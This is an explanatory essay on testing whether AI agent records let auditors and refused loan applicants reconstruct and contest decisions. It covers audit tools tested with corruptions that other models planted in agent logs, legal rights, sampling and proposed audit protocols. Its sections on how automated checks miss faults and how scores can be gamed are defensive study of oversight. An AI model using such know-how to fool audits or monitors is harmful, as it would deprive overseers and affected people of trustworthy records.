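A lender with a million applications will need software to check most of its records, and that software can miss problems too. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested their own audit tools by planting corruptions in archived agent runs.

The runs came from a simulated workplace where facts change while an agent is working. In one task, an insurer's reimbursement limit changes after the agent reads it but before the agent approves a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 handled 1 of 10 such claims correctly, and 9 of 10 when the system showed the current policy again just before approval. Claude Opus 5 rechecked the policy unprompted and got all ten right. The loan agent's mistake is evidently easy to reproduce, at least with some models.

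Before blaming the agent for using an old limit, an auditor has to establish that the limit changed after the agent read it. The archive therefore has separate entries for the page the software sent, what the model received, the change to the limit and the agent's final action. If a corrupted copy dates the change too early, the tools should exclude the run.

Kadu and colleagues had other AI models design the corruptions. For one test, a GPT-6 chat designed the cases from excerpts of the rules, without seeing the tools' code, and the researchers implemented them. For the other, a Gemini agent designed the cases and wrote the program that produced them.

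| | GPT-6 designed, researchers built | Gemini designed and built |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted runs | 26 | 39 |
| Caught | 24 | 25 |
| Accepted as clean | 0 | 12 |
| Neither caught nor accepted | 2 | 2 |
| Sound runs wrongly rejected | 0 of 10 | 3 of 16 |
| Corruptions caught by simple log checks | 19 | 4 |

The tools did much worse when someone else built the cases. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the verdicts in the Gemini agent's answer key, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the key. They still kept the original results as their headline figures, which is right, because dropping disputed cases after seeing the score would defeat the purpose of sealing the answers. They also count runs without a verdict separately, not as successes.

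Taken at face value, the second test shows the tools doing better than the simple log checks, which caught only 4 of 39 corruptions. But if the same rates held in practice and 1 run in 100 were corrupted, only about 3% of the runs the tools rejected would be corrupted. That estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate comes from just 16 sound runs.

The checks also found 11 defects in the researchers' own system. In seven cases, the faulty code had already produced a verdict on an agent's run. A company that relies on automatic checks of its records could well have similar defects without knowing it.

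### A second inspection of the same 32 companies

In real audits, where no problems have been planted, a second inspector's findings can sometimes be used to check what the first auditor missed. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

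The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's office then reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the same figures for the companies and the potential violations. These potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results.

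Both offices reviewed the same published audits, so most of the gap probably comes from how they reviewed them. DLA Piper reports that the department had used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the experts at the city's technology office. Better records might have made little difference to what the department found.

However, the counts couldn't be checked against a sealed list of violations, so the larger number isn't necessarily right. The Comptroller's office was auditing the department and had a reason to look for things it had missed. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to fully investigate all the potential violations. So nobody can say how many of the 17 were real, or how many violations both offices missed.

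The Comptroller's office also planted test complaints about hiring tools by phoning the city's 311 hotline. In 75% of the calls, the complaint never reached the department. One caller was told to take it up with the employer.

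## Can the person affected use the record to contest the decision?

A complaint that reaches the right office is still unlikely to succeed unless the person making it can point to something wrong. With record B, a technical auditor can do this for the refused loan in minutes by checking the policy version. The applicant has only a refusal letter and may not know that the lender kept a record. Even with the record, the applicant could not interpret the version number without the lender's list of policies.

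But the applicant also knows things that the auditor doesn't. If the agent cited a debt in the credit file that belonged to a stranger, the auditor would follow the citation, find the debt and accept it, whereas the applicant would immediately see the mistake. A record can therefore pass a technical audit and still be useless for contesting the decision if the applicant never sees the entry.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and get a review, and it dealt with AI design in general, not with a working agent. Another 28 mentioned the subject without giving a full procedure. Only one person coded the documents, but a second coder would have to disagree very often to close the gap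 between 37 and one. Companies may also have appeal procedures that they don't describe in public.

### Two definitions of contestability

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing compelling information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an institution revoke, review, correct or rerun its decision. To count as compelling, the information only has to meet their triggering standard, by showing a serious possibility of error, so that a review should begin. It does not have to meet their overturn standard, which requires enough information to reverse the decision.

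In the loan case, proof that the agent applied a withdrawn policy should trigger a review. It might not be enough to overturn the refusal, because the lender could still have refused the loan over the missed payments.

Huang and Grote separate contestability from recourse, which means finding out what to change to get a better decision next time. A loan applicant seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and wants advice, while one contesting it believes that it was wrong, and the lender may have reasons not to help.

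*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) describes a broader idea of contestability, in which a system is open to human intervention throughout its life and its controllers stay in dialogue with the people it affects. Huang and Grote quote a fuller version from a 2023 article by Alfrink and three colleagues, in which human intervention is part of a procedural relationship between those people and the controllers.

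The two definitions can give different results for the same lender. Suppose the lender gives every applicant clear evidence of any error but has nobody to read complaints. It does well on the narrow definition, which treats the review procedure as a background condition, and fails on the broad one. The narrow definition is easier to apply to a record, but it assumes a fully automated decision. An employee approved this refusal, so the applicant might also need to challenge what the employee did.

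Governments and companies haven't settled what contestability means either. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 responses to an Australian government paper that proposed contestability as an ethical principle. The respondents agreed that contestability should protect individuals but disagreed about what it was.

### Does "a score of 620 would have been accepted" reveal an error?

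A counterfactual explanation describes how a decision would have changed if some inputs had been different. Software usually produces one by searching for the smallest input change that reverses the result. Unlike a counterfactual reconstruction, it doesn't require restoring and rerunning the original decision. For example, the lender might write to the applicant that it would have accepted a score of 620.

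| What went wrong | Could the applicant tell from that sentence? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used an outdated policy, and the threshold in force was 610 | Only if they knew the current threshold | The policy version and the dates it applied |
| The agent used another applicant's score | Yes, if they knew that their own score was, say, 655 | The score the agent used |
| The credit file included a stranger's debt | No | The entries behind the score |
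| The employee approved the refusal without authority | No | The employee's role and its limits |
| Nothing | No, since there was no error | Not applicable |

In most of these cases, the applicant learns only that they need eight more points. If the file contains a stranger's debt, this advice could lead them to spend months raising a score that should already have been high enough.

Huang and Grote give a similar example, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant's debts are too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio it would have accepted, she can calculate her own and may find that she was already below the limit. The loan applicant in the earlier example can't do this, because a credit agency calculates the score by its own method. Huang and Grote conclude that it is better to ask people directly whether the data about them is correct.

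The lender's choice of counterfactual also matters, because many can be true at once. It might also be true that the agent would have approved the loan without one particular debt, and an applicant told this would recognise the mistake. A lender that wanted to avoid challenges could truthfully send the counterfactual about the score instead. Huang and Grote use the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection.

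Sending every counterfactual isn't practical. Some forms of discrimination appear only in combination: a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if either her sex or her race were different, but accept a white man with the same file. With k characteristics that the lender must not use, and one alternative value for each, there are

2ᵏ − 1

combinations to test. That is seven for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

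Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The applicant could ask what would have happened without the debt they don't recognise. With a language model, each question would need several reruns and an unchanged control, because a single reply could reflect chance. For the same reason, the lender shouldn't promise that a score of 620 "would have been accepted" if the agent sometimes refuses applicants who pass the threshold.

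### What EU law entitles the applicant to

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision if the person consented or a contract required it, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance on the article suggests that the company must review the decision internally, but doesn't specify how.

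The loan applicant may have trouble relying on Article 22 against the lender, because an employee approved the refusal. That approval might not count as human involvement if it was a formality. The applicant might also be able to contest the credit score. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

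Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their personal data, whether or not a machine made the decision. Requesting that data would probably be the quickest way for someone to discover that a stranger's debt had been recorded as theirs. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, people are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

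Sending the loan applicant all 40 megabytes of record A would therefore probably not satisfy the Court. Record B also fits the words "actually applied" better. A lender that doesn't know which policy the agent read might describe the current one, and so clearly explain a rule that played no part in the refusal. The Court's suggestion about different data is less helpful to someone contesting the decision, since a lender might follow it by saying "a score of 620 would have been accepted" without revealing most of the errors in the table.

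Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including some that a human helped make. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right.

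The employee's approval would probably not take the loan agent out of the high-risk class. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect how a system is classified.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear when it takes practical effect. The European Union's amendment of July 2026 postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under remedies. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The exemption for credit systems in service before 2 December 2027, which lasts until their design changes significantly, is also worded to cover the whole Act. Read literally, these provisions mean that the right of an applicant refused a loan today may not cover any system now in use. A court might read the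 exemption more narrowly, since the amendment's preamble discusses it mainly in terms of providers' duties.

### From a log entry to a legal finding

Whether Article 22 covers the refusal depends partly on what the employee did. The log might contain only "user 4471, approve, 14:02:07". Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that entries like this cannot settle this kind of question, however many there are.

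The argument is about yes-or-no findings on particular events, and leaves out general properties such as fairness. A record E answers a question D if there is a procedure f that always recovers the right answer from the record:

f(E) = the truth value of D, in every case within scope.

As with the "undecidable" emails, no such procedure exists if two histories that require different answers leave the same record. Janssen concludes that a record must contain two things, either explicitly or in an equivalent form:

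- **typing**, which assigns an event to a legal category, such as "this click was a human review";
- **the relation** on which the answer depends, such as whether this employee had authority to reverse refusals at that time.

In one of Janssen's examples, an agent reads confidential documents about a deal, and another agent in the same firm sends a message to the trading desk. The firm permits both actions, but together they break the rule against sharing inside information if the message drew on the documents. A list of permitted actions can't establish whether it did. Janssen makes the same argument about three other questions: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a person could have intervened, and whether delegated authority was valid when an agent used it.

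The point about relations is convincing, though it follows almost directly from assuming a log that lacks them. Typing seems less essential, because an investigator with a staff list could work out that user 4471 was a junior employee and decide what the click amounted to. A label could even put the applicant at a disadvantage, because the lender chose it. The applicant may want to dispute the conclusion that the click was "human review", and to do that they need to know whether the employee opened the credit file. Janssen accepts that labels can be false and claims only that typing and relations are necessary, not sufficient.

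Janssen also proposes an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions from different records. One panel would get a plain action log, another the log with a graph of how items were derived from one another, and the third a record with both typing and relations. The main measure is the share of questions answered correctly. If the plain-log panel did as well as the full-record panel on questions about relations, Janssen would consider the criterion false or trivial. Janssen reports no results, and even a clear result would apply to experts rather than to people who had been refused a loan.

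### What the record must preserve for a challenge

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, starts from what a reader needs to do with a record. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things: explain the decision, establish its limits, derive it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. This is a broader use of "sufficient" than for a single question. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, which can be adapted to the loan:

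| Question | What the loan record should contain |
|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | The applicant's request and the terms |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Any doubt about the file or the policy |
| What material was considered? | The score, the credit file entries and their dates |
| Who or what decided? | The agent's part and the employee's part |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | The policy version, the threshold and the comparison |
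| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | A refusal of this application only |
| What does it not establish? | That the applicant is a bad risk elsewhere |
| What must remain true for it to hold? | That the debts are the applicant's |
| Can someone derive it again? | Which steps can be repeated and which took judgement |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | A contact, a deadline and accepted grounds |

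The applicant needs the last row, though a technical auditor could manage without it. The row on what must remain true is also unusually helpful because it would prompt the applicant to check the debts.

Brandes requires such a record only for matters that were unsettled, and considers an ordinary event log enough for the rest. This is a weakness in the loan case, because the refusal would have looked settled to the lender until the applicant objected. A lender would do better to keep the full record for every refusal.

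Brandes also used invented records to test how much automatic checks can establish. A check of the format accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Stricter checks rejected it, but they accepted a false record that described a split vote as unanimous. They also accepted an accurate record of a decision that misapplied its own rule, although a reader could find that error by comparing the rule with the evidence. Because Brandes wrote both the records and the checks, these cases show what such checks can miss but don't measure how often that happens.

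The real examples were 25 statements in a public EU database in which online platforms explain why they restricted content or accounts. In 18 of them, none of the written explanations said why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. None of the 25 named a way to challenge the decision, but the database has no field for that. The law requires platforms to include it in the notice they send to the user, and Brandes didn't examine those notices. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. Nobody has tested whether readers of a sufficient record contest decisions more successfully.

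### Who may see the record, and at what cost?

Shi and DiFranzo argue that the people involved need different views of the same record. An auditor needs policy versions, permissions and the origin of each item. A person affected may need only the action that concerned them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. They recommend linking all the views to one identifier, so that a simplified explanation still matches what happened. For the loan, the applicant's view might fit on one page, with a reference number that leads a reviewer to the full record.

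That page has to be in plain language, as the GDPR requires for information given under Article 15. Companies must normally provide this information free of charge and within a month, with up to two more months for complex requests. Article 86 of the AI Act sets no deadline and no rule on fees.

Using the information to contest a decision can cost far more than getting it. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights among the reasons people don't go to court. A case worker would help, but someone has to pay for one. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that consumer organisations can also bring collective actions under the AI Act. Such an action would suit an outdated policy that affects many applicants better than a stranger's debt mistakenly recorded in one applicant's file.

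Privacy limits access to the full record because it may contain other people's data, such as the details of the stranger whose debt ended up in the file. Repeated questions to a model can also reveal sensitive information or allow someone to copy the model, so Huang and Grote accept a cap on the number of questions. A cap also makes it harder for the applicant to find the error.

Lenders may also claim that their rules are trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that a company can't simply refuse on this ground. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This protects real secrets, but it adds a procedure for someone who wanted a phone contract or a loan. Huang and Grote also worry that people who understand a model can manipulate it, and that privileged applicants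 are best placed to do so. Most of what the loan applicant needs reveals little about the lender's methods: the policy version and its dates, the score used, the entries cited, and the role of the employee who approved the refusal.

These rights could change. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

### Measuring whether challenges work

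Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many had difficulty appealing, often because the platform gave no instructions, and some complained that they never got an answer. A survey like this can reveal obstacles to appealing, but not how many of the decisions were wrong.

An exercise with planted errors could. The organisers would create loan refusals, some sound and some with a known error, and give each to a volunteer who had studied an invented financial history and could therefore recognise a debt that wasn't "theirs". Volunteers who thought the refusal was wrong would challenge it, and the lender's usual reviewers would decide, without knowing which refusals contained errors. The results might look like this:

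| Stage | 100 flawed refusals | 100 sound refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer challenges it | 60 | 40 |
| The lender reviews it | 50 | 25 |
| The lender reverses it | 40 | 5 |

The correction rate is the share of flawed decisions that the lender reverses, here 40%. The wrongful reversal rate is the share of sound decisions that it reverses, here 5%. Wrongful reversals matter too, because a loan granted by mistake can leave someone with debts they can't repay. With 100 cases in each column, the 95% intervals are about 31% to 50% for the correction rate and 2% to 11% for the wrongful reversal rate.

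A lender might prefer to publish the share of reviews that end in a reversal, which is 45 out of 75, or 60%. That figure leaves out the 50 flawed refusals that were never reviewed. The lender could also raise the percentage by making the complaints process so difficult that only people with overwhelming evidence persisted.

The stages also help locate the problem. Forty volunteers with flawed refusals never challenged them, perhaps because nothing they received pointed to the error. Another ten complained but didn't get a review, which suggests that their evidence fell short of the standard for a review or that the lender set that standard too high. In the last ten cases, reviewers upheld the flawed decision. Organisers should count separately any reversal the lender made out of goodwill without finding the error, since the same error could affect the next applicant.

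It is more realistic to assume that only 100 of 10,000 refusals were flawed. If people behaved the same way, the lender would correct 40 flawed refusals and wrongly reverse 495 sound ones. The lender would need much more careful reviewers before inviting everyone to complain.

To measure how much the record helps, organisers could randomly give volunteers the refusal letter alone, the letter with a counterfactual, the letter with a one-page extract from the record, or the extract and an adviser. They should also note the time and money each volunteer spends, and compare volunteers with and without legal knowledge. If the extract raised the correction rate only for volunteers with an adviser, the lender would have more reason to pay for advisers than to add another field to the record.

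## How could the tests be combined, and what would make the score misleading?

A lender that ran every test described so far would have a dozen results, from the share of questions its records answer to the share of flawed refusals it corrects. Regulators and company boards tend to want a single verdict. The easiest way to get one is to average the results, but then good timestamps can offset a missing policy version. For example, record A (the 40-megabyte trace) can get 86% on Solozobov's seven-property score without a policy version.

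### Minimums instead of an average

*Auditable Agents* sets a threshold for each measure. Seven of its ten measures count towards the verdict, including the share of relevant actions in the record, the share of rules an auditor can check, and the level of protection against tampering. A run is auditable only if its record meets all seven thresholds, so strong cryptography can't compensate for missing actions. The other three measures, such as the time needed to verify the record, describe how much time or other resources an audit would take and don't affect the verdict.

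The paper leaves the thresholds to each company and gives no guidance on how high to set them. Even a high threshold can hide a gap, because several of the measures are averages. Suppose the lender requires 85% for both recorded actions and checkable rules. Record A contains all ten of the agent's tool calls and lets an auditor check 27 of the lender's 30 rules, so it passes with 100% and 90%. Record B contains only the four calls that the decision relied on and lets an auditor check 28 rules, so it fails with 40% and 93%. To avoid this result, the lender would have to require that the rules about policy versions be checkable, whatever the overall percentage.

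Solozobov's maturity model, DEMM, uses the lowest score. It rates each property of a decision on five levels:

| Level | How the company answers a question about a decision | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Staff gather evidence by hand after a challenge | Days to weeks |
| 2. Process-attested | Control documents and committees exist, but staff still reconstruct by hand | Hours to days |
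| 3. Property-instrumented | The system captures the property by design, and software reconstructs it | Minutes to hours |
| 4. Sufficiency-tested | Someone has also tested the records against a set of questions, with a pass or fail for each | Not specified |
| 5. Continuously attested | The company also monitors sufficiency and gets an alarm when it drops, for example after a model update | Not specified |

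A company can be at level 4 for who acted and level 2 for what the decision was based on. Its overall level is its lowest level on any property that the auditor's questions involve. For the question "Which policy did the agent apply?", record A is at level 1 and record B at level 3. For "Why did the agent need several attempts to open the credit file?", the levels are reversed. Neither record can reach level 4 until someone tests it.

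The lowest-level rule suits a dispute better than the other two because it starts from a question. But the choice of questions determines which gaps count, and level 1 includes both facts that take weeks to find and facts that nobody can establish. Solozobov has not used the levels to rate any company and describes the thresholds within them as proposals.

*Auditable Agents* also offers a way to report results without combining them. Its Auditability Card has six questions, one for each of the paper's five dimensions and one about lost logs. If neither record has any protection or backup, the lender's cards might read:

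| Question | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | All tool calls and results | The calls the decision relied on |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | All, including failed attempts | All except failed attempts |
| Which policies can a program check? | Those that don't depend on the policy version | Nearly all |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The agent and the approving employee | The same |
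| What protects the record from changes? | Nothing | Nothing |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No fallback | No fallback |

The paper includes a partial card for Aegis, the gate that checks an agent's tool calls. Aegis has the highest level of tamper protection, but the card also shows that its chain of delegation is incomplete and that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs. A single score could have hidden both gaps. The card's weakness is that companies fill it in themselves. The lender could answer the question about policies with "score, income and loan amount" and leave out versions, perhaps without realising that they matter.

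### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose auditors pick 20 refusals at random and reconstruct all of them. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be p²⁰. The lowest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.86.

A perfect result on 20 decisions shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least about 86%. Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and showing at least 99% takes 299.

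Requiring a perfect run is hard on good lenders. If a lender's records really work 99% of the time, it still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59. A larger sample can allow for a few failures while supporting the same 95%:

| Failures allowed | Decisions needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The auditors have to choose a row before they start. If they extend the sample every time they hit a failure, the 95% confidence no longer holds. They also need to draw the sample from the whole period, since 59 refusals from one afternoon probably all used the same policy and software.

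A random sample of all refusals can easily miss unusual ones. If applicants dispute 1 refusal in 100, there is a 55% chance that a sample of 59 contains no disputed refusals. Someone will need the records for disputed refusals, and these decisions may be harder to reconstruct, for instance because a policy had just changed. Disputed decisions, rare types of decision and high-stakes decisions, such as those on mortgages, therefore need their own samples. Small groups need smaller samples. If there are only 100 disputed refusals, 39 successes in a row are enough to support the claim that auditors could reconstruct at least 95 of them.

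### Is it the record or the auditor?

When an auditor fails to reconstruct a decision or misses a planted fault, the cause can be the record or the auditor. Auditors differ a great deal, as the times in the Honeynet contest showed.

Suppose auditor 1 can reconstruct 2 of 10 decisions from records like A and 5 of 10 from records like B, while auditor 2, who is more skilled, can reconstruct 6 and 9. Each auditor reconstructs three more decisions with B. But if the lender gave B to auditor 1 and A to auditor 2, they would reconstruct 5 and 6 decisions respectively, and the lender would conclude that A was better.

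Each auditor should therefore work with both kinds of record, though never on the same decision, because they would remember the answer. The organisers prepare two sets of decisions, X and Y, with an A version and a B version of every record. Half of the auditors get X as A and Y as B, and the other half get X as B and Y as A. If a score is the sum of the auditor's skill, the ease of the set (x or y) and the contribution of the record (a or b), then subtracting each auditor's A score from their own B score removes their skill. The differences in the two groups are

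(b − a) + (y − x) and (b − a) + (x − y),

and their average is b − a, the effect of the record alone.

How much good records help may depend on the auditor's skill. A list of policy versions may not help someone who doesn't know what to compare it with, so the organisers should also publish the difference for each auditor.

Using AI models as auditors makes large samples affordable, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose the lender's records scored 70% last year, and this year's records score 90% with a newer model as the reader. If the new model gets 85% on last year's records, then 15 of the 20 points came from the reader. Those points are a gain for anyone who can use the new model, since inspectability depends on what outsiders can do with a record, but they don't reflect better records. The lender should keep a fixed set of old records and test every new reader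 on them, because the vendor may withdraw the old reader before it can be tested on new records.

A stronger reader can make better use of scattered clues, such as an old policy's wording, but it can't establish a fact if the record contains no evidence about it. It may also guess better, which is another reason to count only findings the record supports. It helps to use a reader built on a different model from the agent it audits, since the two might otherwise share blind spots.

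### How could a lender get a score it doesn't deserve?

A lender that knows the questions in advance can prepare answers to them. If it expects "Which policy version applied?", it could add a field that software fills with the name of the current policy, whatever file the agent read. Every record would then seem to answer the question, but some of the answers would be false. Auditors can catch this by comparing the field with the document system's log. They can also withhold some questions until they have the records. A lender that scores 98% on the published questions and 70% on the withheld ones has probably designed its records around the published questions.

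The sample can mislead even when nobody intends it to, as the first set of transcripts OpenAI gave METR could have done. Outsiders should draw the sample themselves, from a list they have checked against a third party's records, such as the credit agency's log of enquiries. The decisions should also predate the announcement of the audit, because the lender may start keeping better records once it knows about the audit. If an outside party already holds hashes of the old records, the lender can't alter those records without being detected.

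Solozobov names three ways to abuse a maturity score:

- choosing properties that the audit won't test;
- citing whichever model has the most lenient threshold;
- installing several logging tools for show.

Installing tools for show can be persuasive because each tool does record something, even if none of them records the policy version. Solozobov's remedy is to check each question and property separately. Solozobov's remedy for misleading choices of properties is the lowest-level rule, which works only if the company doesn't pick the questions.

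Questionnaires are even easier to pass. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *ComplianceAtlas* that two companies can give similar answers about compliance while having quite different technical problems. They distinguish five kinds of logging gap: missing events, missing fields, short retention, manual or partial capture, and logs not linked to the version of the AI system. Their software sorts questionnaire answers into these gaps. On 41 answers about nine systems, it did so far more accurately than the methods they compared it with. But it reads what a company writes about its logs, not the logs themselves. A lender could also close the last gap by linking its logs to the AI system's version, and still not know which policy document its agent had read.

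An honest audit can also give false assurance. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a privacy assessment that Google submitted to US regulators and that suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, courts had ruled against Google, in some cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than outside standards.

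Facebook's civil rights audit had a different weakness, which was that nothing obliged the company to act on it. The outside auditors published a critical 89-page report in 2020, and Facebook's chief operating officer said the company would not make every change they called for. A lender could likewise publish a poor score and change nothing. A regulator could set a date for a second test and decide in advance what happens if the lender fails again.

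The public might also take "inspectable" to mean "fair", so whoever publishes the score should say next to it that it rates the records, not the decisions.

### Do the logging standards require a test?

Two standards on AI logging are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and EN 18229-1 builds on it for the EU's AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

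The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is close to the right idea, but it doesn't include letting an applicant challenge one refusal. The draft also ties how long logs are kept to the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the company must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. This could help people who object late, though a refused loan may not count as irreversible.

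Neither draft has a section on testing whether anyone can reconstruct a decision. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) lists the sections of an earlier draft of the international standard, which cover the design of the logging system, the events that trigger an entry, the information to log, and storage and access. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes both standards as of that December, mentions no such test either. According to VDE, the information to log under the international draft is mostly errors and how the system handled them, plus context such as times and user IDs, so Record A would do well on that list.

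The omission could matter because once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the listing of a quality management standard on 19 October 2026. The logging standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for credit systems begin. If the Journal lists it without a reconstruction test, a company could benefit from the presumption even if nobody had ever tried to reconstruct one of its decisions.

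There may still be time to add a test, but outsiders need to know what the committees are discussing. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about the committees' work.

### A proposed protocol

The proposed protocol below combines the methods described so far. Nobody has tried it as a whole, and the times are guesses. It assumes a lender with a year of loan refusals and a team of outside auditors.

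| Step | What happens | Auditor hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the questions | Auditors and a consumer organisation write 12 questions from past complaints, mark six as essential, and keep four secret, including two essential ones | 40 |
| 2. Test the auditors | Eight auditors each read 20 practice records, half of them with an essential field deleted, at 30 minutes each | 80 |
| 3. Check completeness | Auditors try to trace 124 of the credit agency's enquiries to the lender's records, at 10 minutes each | 21 |
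| 4. Reconstruct decisions | Auditors read 124 ordinary, 124 disputed and 124 high-stakes refusals, at 30 minutes each | 186 |
| 5. Check the findings | Another auditor checks whether the cited evidence supports each answer, at 10 minutes per refusal | 62 |
| 6. Plant problems | Two auditors each examine 40 test applications, half of them faulty, at 30 minutes each | 40 |
| 7. Rerun decisions | Auditors rerun ten disputed refusals with one thing changed, at two hours each | 20 |
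| 8. Test challenges | Auditors score 200 volunteers' attempts to contest test refusals, at 15 minutes each | 50 |
| **Total** | | **499** |

That is about 12 weeks of work for one person, not counting the volunteers' time or the lender's. The estimate depends mostly on step 4. If each refusal took two hours instead of 30 minutes, the total would be 1,057 hours. If an AI reader passed step 2, it could do most of step 4, with people still checking its findings in step 5.

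Step 2 uses the swapped design, so it also shows how much the deleted fields matter. An auditor who claims to have found the deleted fact in more than one of the ten incomplete records doesn't take part in step 4.

A refusal in step 4 counts as a success only if the auditor reaches a supported finding on all six essential questions. "Cannot be determined" counts against the record even when it is the right answer. In step 3, an enquiry counts as a success if it leads to a record or to a documented reason for not having one, such as a withdrawn application. **The lender passes if each of the four samples (one in step 3 and three in step 4) has no more than two failures.** If a group has fewer than 124 decisions, the auditors read them all and require success in at least 95%.

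The rule doesn't average results, so a lender whose true success rate is below 95% in any sampled group has at most a 5% chance of passing. The rule is also hard for good lenders to pass. A lender with a true rate of 99% in all four groups would pass about 58% of the time, and one with 99.5% would pass about 90% of the time.

The auditors publish the results of steps 6 to 8 alongside the pass or fail result. They don't count towards it, because they also depend on the auditors' skill, the AI model and the lender's complaints staff, and nobody yet knows what a good result would be. If identifying a planted fault or resolving a volunteer's complaint requires a fact that the records don't contain, the auditors add an essential question about that fact to the next audit.

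A lender that kept only records like A would fail quickly. Those records don't identify the policy version, so the first three refusals sampled would all fail, and the auditors could stop after an hour and a half. A lender with records like B could pass, but only if it had also kept its old policies.
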